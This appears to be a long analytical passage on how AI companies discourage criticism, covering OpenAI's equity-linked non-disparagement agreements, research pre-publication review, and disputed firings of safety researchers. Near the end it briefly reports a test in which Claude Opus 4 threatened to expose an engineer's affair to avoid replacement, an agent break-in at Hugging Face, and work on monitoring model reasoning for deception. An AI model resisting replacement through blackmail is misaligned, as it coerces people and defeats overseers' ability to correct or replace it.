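OpenAI also kept its power over share sales, and CNBC (2024) reported on 11 June that former employees were still worried about it. Later that month, OpenAI began allowing former employees who had joined competitors to take part in tender offers, and it promised not to use a clause that let it buy back units at "fair market value" whenever it chose, according to Newsio (2024). Current employees kept priority if sellers offered more than investors had agreed to buy. OpenAI applied looser rules in a tender offer that December.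 Fortune (2024) noted at the time that even the leaders of Anthropic, who had left OpenAI to found a rival, might be able to sell any shares they still held.

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that OpenAI's agreements broke the agency's rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. In a letter dated 1 July, they asked the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce those rules swiftly and aggressively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They also sent the letter to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime advocate for whistleblowers.

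Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was concerned about OpenAI's employment and severance agreements as well as its non-disparagement terms. The company's promises in May had mainly covered people who had left. Current employees who wanted to contact a regulator could not tell from a promise about vested equity whether their employment contracts allowed it.

### What the threat was worth

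If a former researcher has $2 million in vested equity, and there is a 5 percent chance that OpenAI will take it away because she publishes a critical article, her expected loss from publishing is $100,000. If the article is worth $20,000 to her, in satisfaction or in its effect on the company, she will publish only if she thinks the chance of losing the equity is below 1 percent.

For someone with most of her wealth in the company, $100,000 understates the deterrent. Kokotajlo estimated that his equity was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. If the researcher's $2 million is also 85 percent of her wealth, she has about $2.35 million in total and would keep only $350,000 after losing it. Economists often allow for this by assuming that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally whether one is rich or poor. The certain loss that would be as bad as the gamble is then a fraction *c*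 of her wealth, where

ln(1 − c) = 0.05 × ln(1 − 0.85).

This gives a *c* of about 9 percent, so she would give up roughly $210,000 to remove a danger that she thinks has a 5 percent chance of happening.

The decision to sign in the first place was even easier. An employee who refused immediately put her whole stake at risk, which she could avoid by signing and keeping quiet. Most people have no criticism to publish when they leave a job, so the right to criticise may seem worth little to them. They may want it only years later, when a new model or policy worries them. OpenAI required the signature before most departing employees could know whether they would want to criticise the company.

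OpenAI has said that it never cancelled anyone's equity, and no former employee appears to have contradicted this. That matters a great deal to anyone who feared for their savings, but a company can discourage criticism with a clause it has never enforced. If the threat of losing equity persuades everyone to sign and keep quiet, the company has no occasion to carry it out. Carrying it out would also have exposed the agreement and invited a lawsuit that OpenAI might well have lost.

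The statement does not show that the clause was effective, either. Lawyers put severe terms into contracts out of caution, and former employees may have ignored them or had nothing critical to say. The emails are better evidence than the clause alone, because they show company representatives using the threat to get signatures. Vox reported that most of the former employees gave in to the pressure. This shows that the pressure affected who signed, but not how much criticism the signers would otherwise have published.

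The 5 percent in the example is the researcher's own estimate. The secrecy of the agreements kept her from improving it, because she could not easily ask other former employees whether OpenAI had ever taken anyone's equity. Once the company said publicly that it never had and never would, she might reasonably have cut her estimate to 0.5 percent, which reduces the expected loss to $10,000.

Until the policy changed in June, OpenAI's control over equity sales could have replaced much of that deterrent. If she thinks she has a 10 percent chance of being excluded from tender offers, and exclusion would halve what her equity is worth to her, her expected loss is again $100,000.

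Some former employees stayed silent for reasons other than money. One signer who went on to test AI models wrote in 2024 that financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had sold her equity the year before, and until then it had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take it back. She wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. In her experience, confidentiality duties, the companies' informal power over research collaborations, and researchers' wish to remain neutral experts did more to limit criticism, so the release would have changed little for people like her.

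### Who spoke after the release

The memo created a rough natural experiment because it removed one reason for silence on a known date. Some former employees then became more critical. Less than two weeks later, on 4 June, a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy and published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public. Besides Kokotajlo, the former employees who gave their names were William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Ziegler.

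Saunders resigned in February 2024 and replied "no comment" when asked publicly why. In June he told The New York Times that he had not joined OpenAI to release things first and fix them afterwards. This shift from silence to criticism is what one would expect if the agreement had restrained him.

Other events in those weeks could have had the same effect. The NZ Herald story says the resignations of Sutskever and Leike galvanised former employees to speak out. Piper's articles had also led reporters to seek them out, and the scandal had given them something new to criticise. Signing a letter in a group is also less lonely than criticising an employer alone.

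Kokotajlo and Leike had both spoken before the memo, so it cannot have prompted their criticism. In April, Kokotajlo had given his reason for leaving. On 17 May, while the exit agreements were still in force, Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". The former employees who gave documents to Vox also took a risk before they were released from the agreements, though anonymously. Few people defied the threat openly, and one of those who did was willing to give up most of his wealth.

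The new criticism contained few specific allegations. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees, he said, believed the version contained an unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model and said that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Kokotajlo also said that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but little had changed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers expecting "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed.

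The former employees may have given few details because they had nothing more serious to report and disagreed with OpenAI only about priorities and attitude. They may also have been held back by their duties of confidentiality, which remained because the memo lifted only the ban on criticism. They could now call the company reckless, but they still could not safely describe the internal test or the meeting that had convinced them. The lack of detail is to be expected under either explanation.

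In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left in recent months. In January 2025, the safety researcher Steven Adler publicly criticised the race to build such systems, and Nolan (2025) wrote that several former employees had joined the critics. Kokotajlo had never signed the agreement, so the release from it cannot explain what he said, although the promise not to cancel his equity may have made speaking less financially risky.

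Most former employees still said nothing in public. Outsiders who compiled a list about a week after the memo estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, and found five who had publicly confirmed their release. This silence is weak evidence of continuing fear, because few people announce a change in their legal obligations, and Piper heard privately from many others OpenAI had released.

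Unlike the state laws that Sockin and colleagues studied, the memo left no ready comparison group. OpenAI released most of its former staff at once, during a scandal, and only a handful spoke. A fairer test would compare people who had signed with people who had left before any of their equity vested, since the company had nothing to cancel for the second group. If criticism rose much more among the signers after the release, the agreements had probably kept them quiet. The existing evidence suggests that the release helped some people to speak, but not how many or how much they had been holding back.

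### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic's use of non-disparagement agreements became public soon afterwards, in mid-2024, when a member of an online AI safety forum wrote that the company had asked departing staff to sign them and keep them secret. The writer later clarified that this meant at least one employee, not everyone who had left.

Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish confirmed in a reply on the forum that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had recognised that this routine use was a problem and had been removing the terms since 1 June 2024, little more than a week after OpenAI's memo. But he added that Anthropic had "never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity".

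A severance agreement differs substantially from OpenAI's threat to vested equity because it offers a departing employee extra money in exchange for promises. If she refuses, she keeps everything she has already earned. Suppose the payment is $60,000 and she thinks there is a 5 percent chance of having to repay it if she criticises the company. Her expected loss is $3,000, compared with $100,000 for the OpenAI researcher. Someone who resigns without severance pay would not face this choice. Such terms are also common in severance agreements at other startups, whereas OpenAI's threat was unusual.

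The secrecy was similar to OpenAI's. McCandlish first said that some of the agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. The forum member replied that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade it. McCandlish then wrote that everyone was now free to say they had signed, "regardless of whether there was a non-disclosure previously preventing it", but the original wording remains in dispute. The evidence about Anthropic also relies more on the accounts of the people involved, because nobody has published a collection of its exit papers comparable to the one from OpenAI.

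### The stakes in 2026

The sums involved have grown since 2024. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages about $1.5 million per employee across a staff of roughly 4,000 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). A 5 percent chance of losing that amount would be an expected loss of $75,000. Some very large awards probably raise the average, so many employees would have less to lose.

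Large unsold holdings do not always keep people quiet. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher, with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company went public and a further waiting period passed. Within a day he wrote publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell when they could. His own shares, which he told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, were a "huge proportion" of his net worth, would have lost value if investors had believed him.

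Ho, though, was criticising a share price rather than the safety of a model. He had also just founded a company that planned to sell training data to the same AI developers, which gave him a reason not to offend them and a reason to publicise his views on where the industry was going. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had no vested equity to protect.

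A stock market listing would weaken one of the powers OpenAI held in 2024, because former employees could sell their shares through an ordinary broker after the waiting period instead of depending on a place in a tender offer. It would not affect promises people have already made about what they will say. Google has been public for two decades, and some of its staff have still petitioned against their own promises of this kind.

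## Company review of research before publication

A researcher at a frontier AI developer normally needs the company's permission before submitting a paper to a conference or journal, and a refusal can keep an unwelcome result from everyone outside the company.

### How review works

The author sends a draft to a manager and to reviewers the company picks. The reviewers may include other scientists, lawyers, public relations staff and security specialists. They can approve the paper, ask for changes, delay it or reject it.

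Authors can usually tell whether a draft gives away a trade secret or contains someone's personal data, so refusals on those grounds are easy to predict. Damage to the company's reputation is harder to foresee, because it depends on what is in the news and who happens to read the draft. Authors learn what reviewers will refuse from written rules, comments on their own drafts and what happens to their colleagues. If reviewers refuse a paper without giving reasons, its author has to guess whether they objected to one paragraph or the whole subject.

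Refusals can also change which questions researchers ask. Suppose a researcher can spend the next six months on one of two papers. A study of bias in the company's product would be worth 15 points to her if it were published, and a routine paper that reviewers are sure to approve would be worth 10. She should choose the bias study only if she thinks it has more than a two-thirds chance of approval. If she has seen reviewers approve three of four such papers, she will estimate a 75 percent chance and choose the bias study. If they then refuse hers, the record falls to three out of five, or 60 percent, and next time she will propose the routine paper.

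A researcher who has given up sensitive subjects gets no new evidence about how reviewers would treat her work on them. The reviewers may have become more lenient, but she will find out only if somebody else submits a paper on such a subject. Suppose 20 of every 100 papers concern sensitive subjects, and reviewers approve half of those and 95 percent of the rest. The overall approval rate is 86 percent, and it rises to 95 percent once researchers give up the sensitive subjects. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that researchers feel free to study what they like.

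### Google's dispute over a language-model paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. Gebru and several co-authors had warned in a paper that large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and now power chatbots, pick up biased and hateful language from websites. They also argued that relying on "datasets too large to document" is inherently risky, because documentation allows people to hold developers accountable, as quoted in VentureBeat. Google already used one of these models in its search engine, according to Fortune (2020).

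Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take her name off it, but she refused to do either, according to a New York Times account that Silicon Republic cites. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback, Columbia Journalism Review reports. He also said it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research, including work on reducing the harms it described.

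Gebru objected mainly to the procedure. In an email to colleagues quoted by Data Center Dynamics, she complained that a privileged person could block a paper "with zero conversation". Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, wrote publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held Gebru's paper to an unusual standard. Missing references are also a common fault that authors can fix before the final version, so they do not explain well why Google wanted the paper withdrawn.

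The two sides agree on much of what happened next. Gebru told Google that she would not withdraw the paper without further discussion, and that she would resign after a suitable period if it refused to talk. Google replied that it could not meet her demands, accepted her resignation at once and cut off her accounts. In his email, as quoted by VentureBeat, Dean said Gebru had written that she would leave and "work on an end date". Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her over the email to her colleagues. Google can reasonably say that she first raised the possibility of leaving, but Google decided that she would go immediately, when she had proposed to leave later and only if it refused to talk.

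Her email also shows that she had lost faith in internal complaints before she left. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published the text, in which she told colleagues that writing more documents "will tire you out but no one will listen". Milliken and her colleagues found the same sense of futility in other workplaces.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* came out anyway in March 2021, and the dispute probably brought it many more readers. Some of its authors worked at the University of Washington and did not need Google's approval to publish. A paper written entirely by Google staff would not have had that route to publication.

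### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters revealed that Google had added a second layer of research review in June 2020 (*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, Insurance Journal, 2020). Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of dozens of subjects, including bias in Google's own services, face analysis, the oil industry, China, Covid-19, religion and systems that recommend content. Google explained on an internal web page that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

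Consultation before the work starts can save a researcher from wasting six months. But if it discourages a project, there may be no draft to compare with the published version.

Reuters found drafts of some papers that Google had reviewed. One draft, a study of recommendation systems, named YouTube, which Google owns, and raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. The authors removed every reference to Google products, and the published version says that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It does not credit the Google researchers, for reasons Reuters could not establish.

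The changes to the other two papers were narrower than those to the recommendation paper, whose final version would give readers a different view of the technology from the draft. Researchers softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate in a paper on foreign-language text after reviewers asked them to. The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and cut a passage on possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law, but kept the finding.

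Mitchell told Reuters that blocking appropriate research on grounds unrelated to good peer review would be "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment on the report. Earlier that month, Dean had said that the company supported research on AI ethics and that its scientists had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. He also said he was working to make review less cumbersome. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the new process.

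### Mitchell's dismissal and Google's changes

Google locked Mitchell out of its computer network in January 2021. Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, thought this might be a prelude to firing her. Google fired her a month later and told Axios that its review had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees".

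Mitchell had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru, and Axios had reported in January that she was using automated searches of her own messages to look for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google could therefore have had both its stated reason and a retaliatory motive. Companies dismiss people for copying confidential files, but those files may also be the only proof of mistreatment. To distinguish between the two motives, an investigator would need to know how Google treated other employees who had moved similar files without criticising the company, and Google has not published that information.

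Colleagues protested in an open letter after Gebru left, and Google declined to comment on it. AFP reported that Google put Marian Croak, one of its few Black executives, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI a day before it fired Margaret Mitchell. Samy Bengio, a senior scientist, resigned after Gebru's and Mitchell's dismissals and joined Apple, according to reports collected in NDTV's *Margaret Mitchell*.

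Google also promised to change how it reviewed research. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports that executives told staff in February 2021 that new procedures would take effect before July, and that teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks. Dean conceded at the same meeting that the rules on sensitive topics were confusing. A questionnaire can make refusals easier to predict, which should reduce the part of the chilling effect that comes from uncertainty, but it does not help a researcher who correctly predicts that reviewers will reject a study of bias in Google's products.

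### Later disputes at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By 2025 the reported reasons for holding papers back had become more commercial. Seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times about stricter vetting. The new rules imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

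An embargo that protects a new technique from competitors is an ordinary trade-secret measure, and it delays favorable results as much as unfavorable ones. Other reported restrictions are harder to justify as trade-secret protection. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind told the Financial Times that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the lab denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it gave the affected company time to fix them before publication.

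A scientist who leaves DeepMind over a refusal to allow publication may also hesitate to describe it because of a non-disparagement clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many staff signed the clause as a condition of employment. Google says it does not plan to enforce it.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on preparing for very powerful AI, left the company in October 2024 after six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He considered some limits reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". His other reasons for leaving were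 that he wanted to be less biased and felt he had done much of what he came to do. He could not say which reason weighed most.

Brundage wrote that he had already told OpenAI's executives and board a fair amount about what the company needed to do. In his case, the limits applied to what he could tell the public. OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment, but told other outlets that it supported his decision to do policy research outside industry.

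Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025, frustrated by limits on publishing certain kinds of work. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to WIRED's sources, cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The sources also said that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harm, and that at least one other member of the team had left in recent months.

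According to WIRED, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, since it was putting the technology into the world. A spokesperson said that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Kwon's argument is a good reason for OpenAI to work on remedies for job losses, but a weaker reason to delay an estimate of those losses, because governments and workers could use the estimate before OpenAI has a remedy.

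OpenAI has since published *The AI jobs transition framework*, which warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". It estimates that 18 percent of US jobs are at relatively higher risk in the near term, although Morningstar presents the study as an answer to gloomier forecasts. The report shows that OpenAI is willing to publish a substantial estimate of risk, but it cannot settle Cunningham's complaint, which concerned work that outsiders have not seen.

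### Telling review from suppression

Reviewers protect trade secrets and keep attackers from learning about security weaknesses. They also catch mistakes, which matters because a false claim about safety can mislead people whether it is alarming or reassuring.

Review is difficult when the same passage contains both a trade secret and a safety warning. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings with outside evaluators told Reuters in October 2026 that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. Suppose a researcher finds that a new training method makes a model more likely to deceive its users. The details of the method may be a trade secret, but the company could remove them and still publish the finding. If reviewers also reject the version without those details, the need to protect the method doesn't explain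 their decision.

OpenAI says it usually removes secret details from outside evaluators' reports and lets the evaluators state when it has made large cuts (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). If employees could do the same in their papers, readers would at least know that something was missing.

A company could also compare how often its reviewers refuse favourable and unfavourable papers. If they refused 5 of 100 papers favourable to its products (5 percent) and 12 of 40 unfavourable ones (30 percent), the difference would be a warning sign of bias but not proof, because a paper about a weakness is more likely to contain details that an attacker could use. A fair comparison would match papers on similar subjects and look at the reasons reviewers gave. It would also have to count proposals that researchers dropped after an early conversation,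 or it would miss researchers who had stopped asking for approval.

Labs do publish findings that make their products look bad. In 2025, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model learned that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of trials. OpenAI reported the same year that its o3 model gave false answers to 33 percent of a set of questions about people, about twice the rate of its predecessor, o1.

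These reports show that companies publish some unfavourable results. Anthropic may have had mixed motives, because a frightening result can also advertise how powerful a model is and how carefully its maker tests it. That explanation does not fit OpenAI's figure, which only made a new product look less reliable than an old one. But neither company has published a list of the papers it refused to publish.

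Companies also sometimes release a model before publishing such a report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual summary of its safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming", but a week later it had not appeared. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the equivalent report for its Deep Research tool weeks late. Such delays could come from overworked staff as easily as from a wish to hide bad results.

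## Firings at OpenAI with disputed reasons, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has fired several employees who had studied risks or raised concerns about them, and five of them later disputed the company's reasons. OpenAI accused one of the five of leaking, one of sexual discrimination and three of mishandling sensitive information. Their former colleagues had to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence.

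### Two earlier firings

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher in April 2024. Aschenbrenner worked on Sutskever and Leike's team. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported the firings.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He said he shared the memo with board members after a serious security incident, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for very powerful AI, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comment. He considered sharing documents this way normal practice at the company. He also said OpenAI told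 him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure. Both sides agree that he shared a document with outsiders, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and whether his memo to the board affected the punishment. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the document gave OpenAI grounds to discipline him and the memo made the punishment harsher, so an employee who shared the same document but had never written to the board might have kept his job. That possibility could make other staff hesitate to write to the board, whose job is to supervise the executives.

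Ryan Beiermeister led the team that wrote the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products. She opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, and OpenAI fired her in January 2026. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male coworker, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI also said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised.

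Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objecting to the launch, and that she had also raised concerns about child safety. They argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and they call this "its own message to everyone still inside the company". They were campaigning for a new law, and they assume that staff suspected retaliation. The firing gave employees a new reason to fear raising safety concerns only if they disbelieved the discrimination finding, in which case they had reason to fear for their reputations as well as their jobs.

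OpenAI has a good reason not to publish its evidence against Beiermeister, because a discrimination case involves the privacy of at least one other employee. Her colleagues may therefore never learn whether the accusation was true.

### The firings of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the three bodies that oversee safety at the company. Each also posted their own account online.

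Much of their work concerned monitorability, or how well people can follow what an AI system is doing and why. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets a person or another program check it for signs of deception. Newer designs could make this reasoning harder to read. The three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them, according to the Journal's later account, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026).

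Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, during its investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software company Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to his post, cited in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the only reason he received was how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody told him which messages were at fault and OpenAI put nothing in writing.

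"Talking to METR was my job," Korbak replied. In the letter, he and his colleagues added that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the unprecedented investigation, and that he had made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

Balesni tested models for behaviour their developers did not intend and worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

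Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and IT failed to remove her access when she asked. She says the executive's messages appeared among her own and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

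These three accusations are quite different, but "mishandling sensitive information" could describe either opening the wrong email or passing a model's design to an outsider. The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo. The three wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October, saying of the fired researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). In the same statement, the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

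OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once. It also gave NPR a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on 7 October, the day before the three published their letter. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the research leader wrote, adding that OpenAI strongly agreed with what the three recommended, which was to keep working with outside auditors, preserve monitorability and support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

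Korbak's account only partly fits this. He says OpenAI gave his communication with METR as its only reason for firing him. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of the case against at least one of those fired. Reasons that change after a dismissal can be a sign of pretext, but the manager in the exit meeting may have given a short version of a longer finding. Only a written record could show whether the other violations were already part of the case that day.

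More of the alleged conduct emerged later in October. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a safety group that had joined METR's investigation. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

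Many people routinely use disappearing messages in case somebody steals their phone, though the messages could also be a way to hide a leak. Once they are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether the researchers revealed a secret. A company could reasonably forbid such messages for work on an investigation, where it needs a record of what outsiders have learned. Breaking that rule would justify a dismissal only if staff had known about it beforehand.

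OpenAI had reasons to take leaks seriously that autumn. On 1 September, The Information had published an article about a secret technique behind the Astra models. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information central to OpenAI's inquiry concerned the architecture of its infrastructure. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the firings also followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The three researchers denied being the source for The Information's article and said that it had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

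OpenAI said in its statement that its work required "a high degree of trust". Safety researchers need to see unreleased models, known weaknesses and records of failures, and a company that fears leaks will show these things to fewer researchers. Outside evaluators also depend on the company trusting them and their contacts to protect what they see. A stolen model design could also help a less careful developer catch up. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument when he complained that OpenAI's security was too weak.

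This is a good argument for strict rules and for punishing people who knowingly break them, but it doesn't establish that these three did. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI would keep the details from the people it had fired. Employers often say little in public about a dismissal, to protect the person's privacy or to avoid a lawsuit, but neither reason prevents a company from telling a former employee which document he should not have sent. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

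### What colleagues learn from an unexplained firing

A justified firing can still discourage legitimate work. Colleagues know what the dismissed person did in general, but often do not know which part of it the company punished. After reading both sides' statements, an OpenAI employee could have believed that any of these had cost Korbak or Balesni his job:

- giving an outsider confidential details of a model or of the company's systems
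- using messages that delete themselves
- talking to evaluators more often or more frankly than managers liked
- pressing for limits on designs that the company wanted to pursue

OpenAI has the right to forbid the first and could reasonably restrict the second. The third was part of both men's jobs, and OpenAI says it does not punish the fourth. But a cautious employee may stop doing all four. Korbak and his colleagues made the same point when they wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

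Suppose a researcher talks to an outside evaluator as part of her job and puts the risk of being fired for it at 1 percent a year. After the firings, she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that OpenAI was punishing such contact. If it was, she puts her own risk at 10 percent, and if it was not, her risk remains 1 percent. Her new estimate is

(1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 1%) = 4%.

If she would lose $1 million in unvested equity by being fired, the expected cost of the same conversations has risen from $10,000 to $40,000 a year. This calculation does not assume that OpenAI acted in bad faith.

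If OpenAI convinced her that her fired colleagues had given away a model's design, her estimate would return to 1 percent, and the firings would deter only leaks. If she learned that the company had objected to the contact itself, her estimate would rise to 10 percent, but she would at least know to get written permission before the next call.

OpenAI could give staff much of this information without discussing individuals. It could tell employees which subjects they may discuss with approved evaluators, which kinds of document they may not send them, and that they must use a recorded channel. Explaining the rules would reduce the company's flexibility somewhat, and a very detailed explanation might help a future leaker avoid detection, but researchers cannot follow rules that they have to infer from who has been fired.

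The firings could also make managers more cautious. Balesni says he checked in with his managers and believed senior people supported his work. Managers who hear this may hesitate to approve documents for outside groups, since approval did not protect him and might now reflect badly on whoever gave it. Requests could then take longer to approve, or researchers could stop making them, even if the official policy stayed the same.

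The people a company fires may also have been the most willing to object. As in the earlier example of ten worried researchers, losing the one who would speak first can keep the others quiet. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition using the word. Whatever the reason for the firing, if people like her leave, the remaining staff may hold the same opinions but be slower to act on them.

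Wang told her former colleagues that the lesson they should draw was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". She also wrote that the three of them were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. Staff who remember Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister may see a pattern. However, the cases that become public will tend to involve critics even if OpenAI treats everyone alike, because reporters are much more likely to write about a fired safety researcher than about an unknown employee fired for the same offence.

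### Whether colleagues became afraid to speak

In a letter published a week after news of the firings broke, Korbak and his co-authors wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". A week was too soon to detect much change in how people worked. They also had an interest in showing that OpenAI had done wider harm, and they gave no examples of employees dropping a concern or cancelling a meeting.

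They were still in a better position than most outsiders to know. Wang wrote that they were hearing of vague rumours spread inside the company to discredit them. This implies that some people at OpenAI were not too afraid to pass on what they had heard. One would also expect employees who did not want to object in a meeting to contact a former colleague privately.

Forlini wrote that OpenAI's staff appeared to be still discussing and arguing about the firings that week. Open argument would count against a general silence, but employees might debate whether their colleagues deserved dismissal and still avoid the subjects they thought had led to it. A change in how freely researchers criticised a launch or asked an outside expert for advice would be more relevant.

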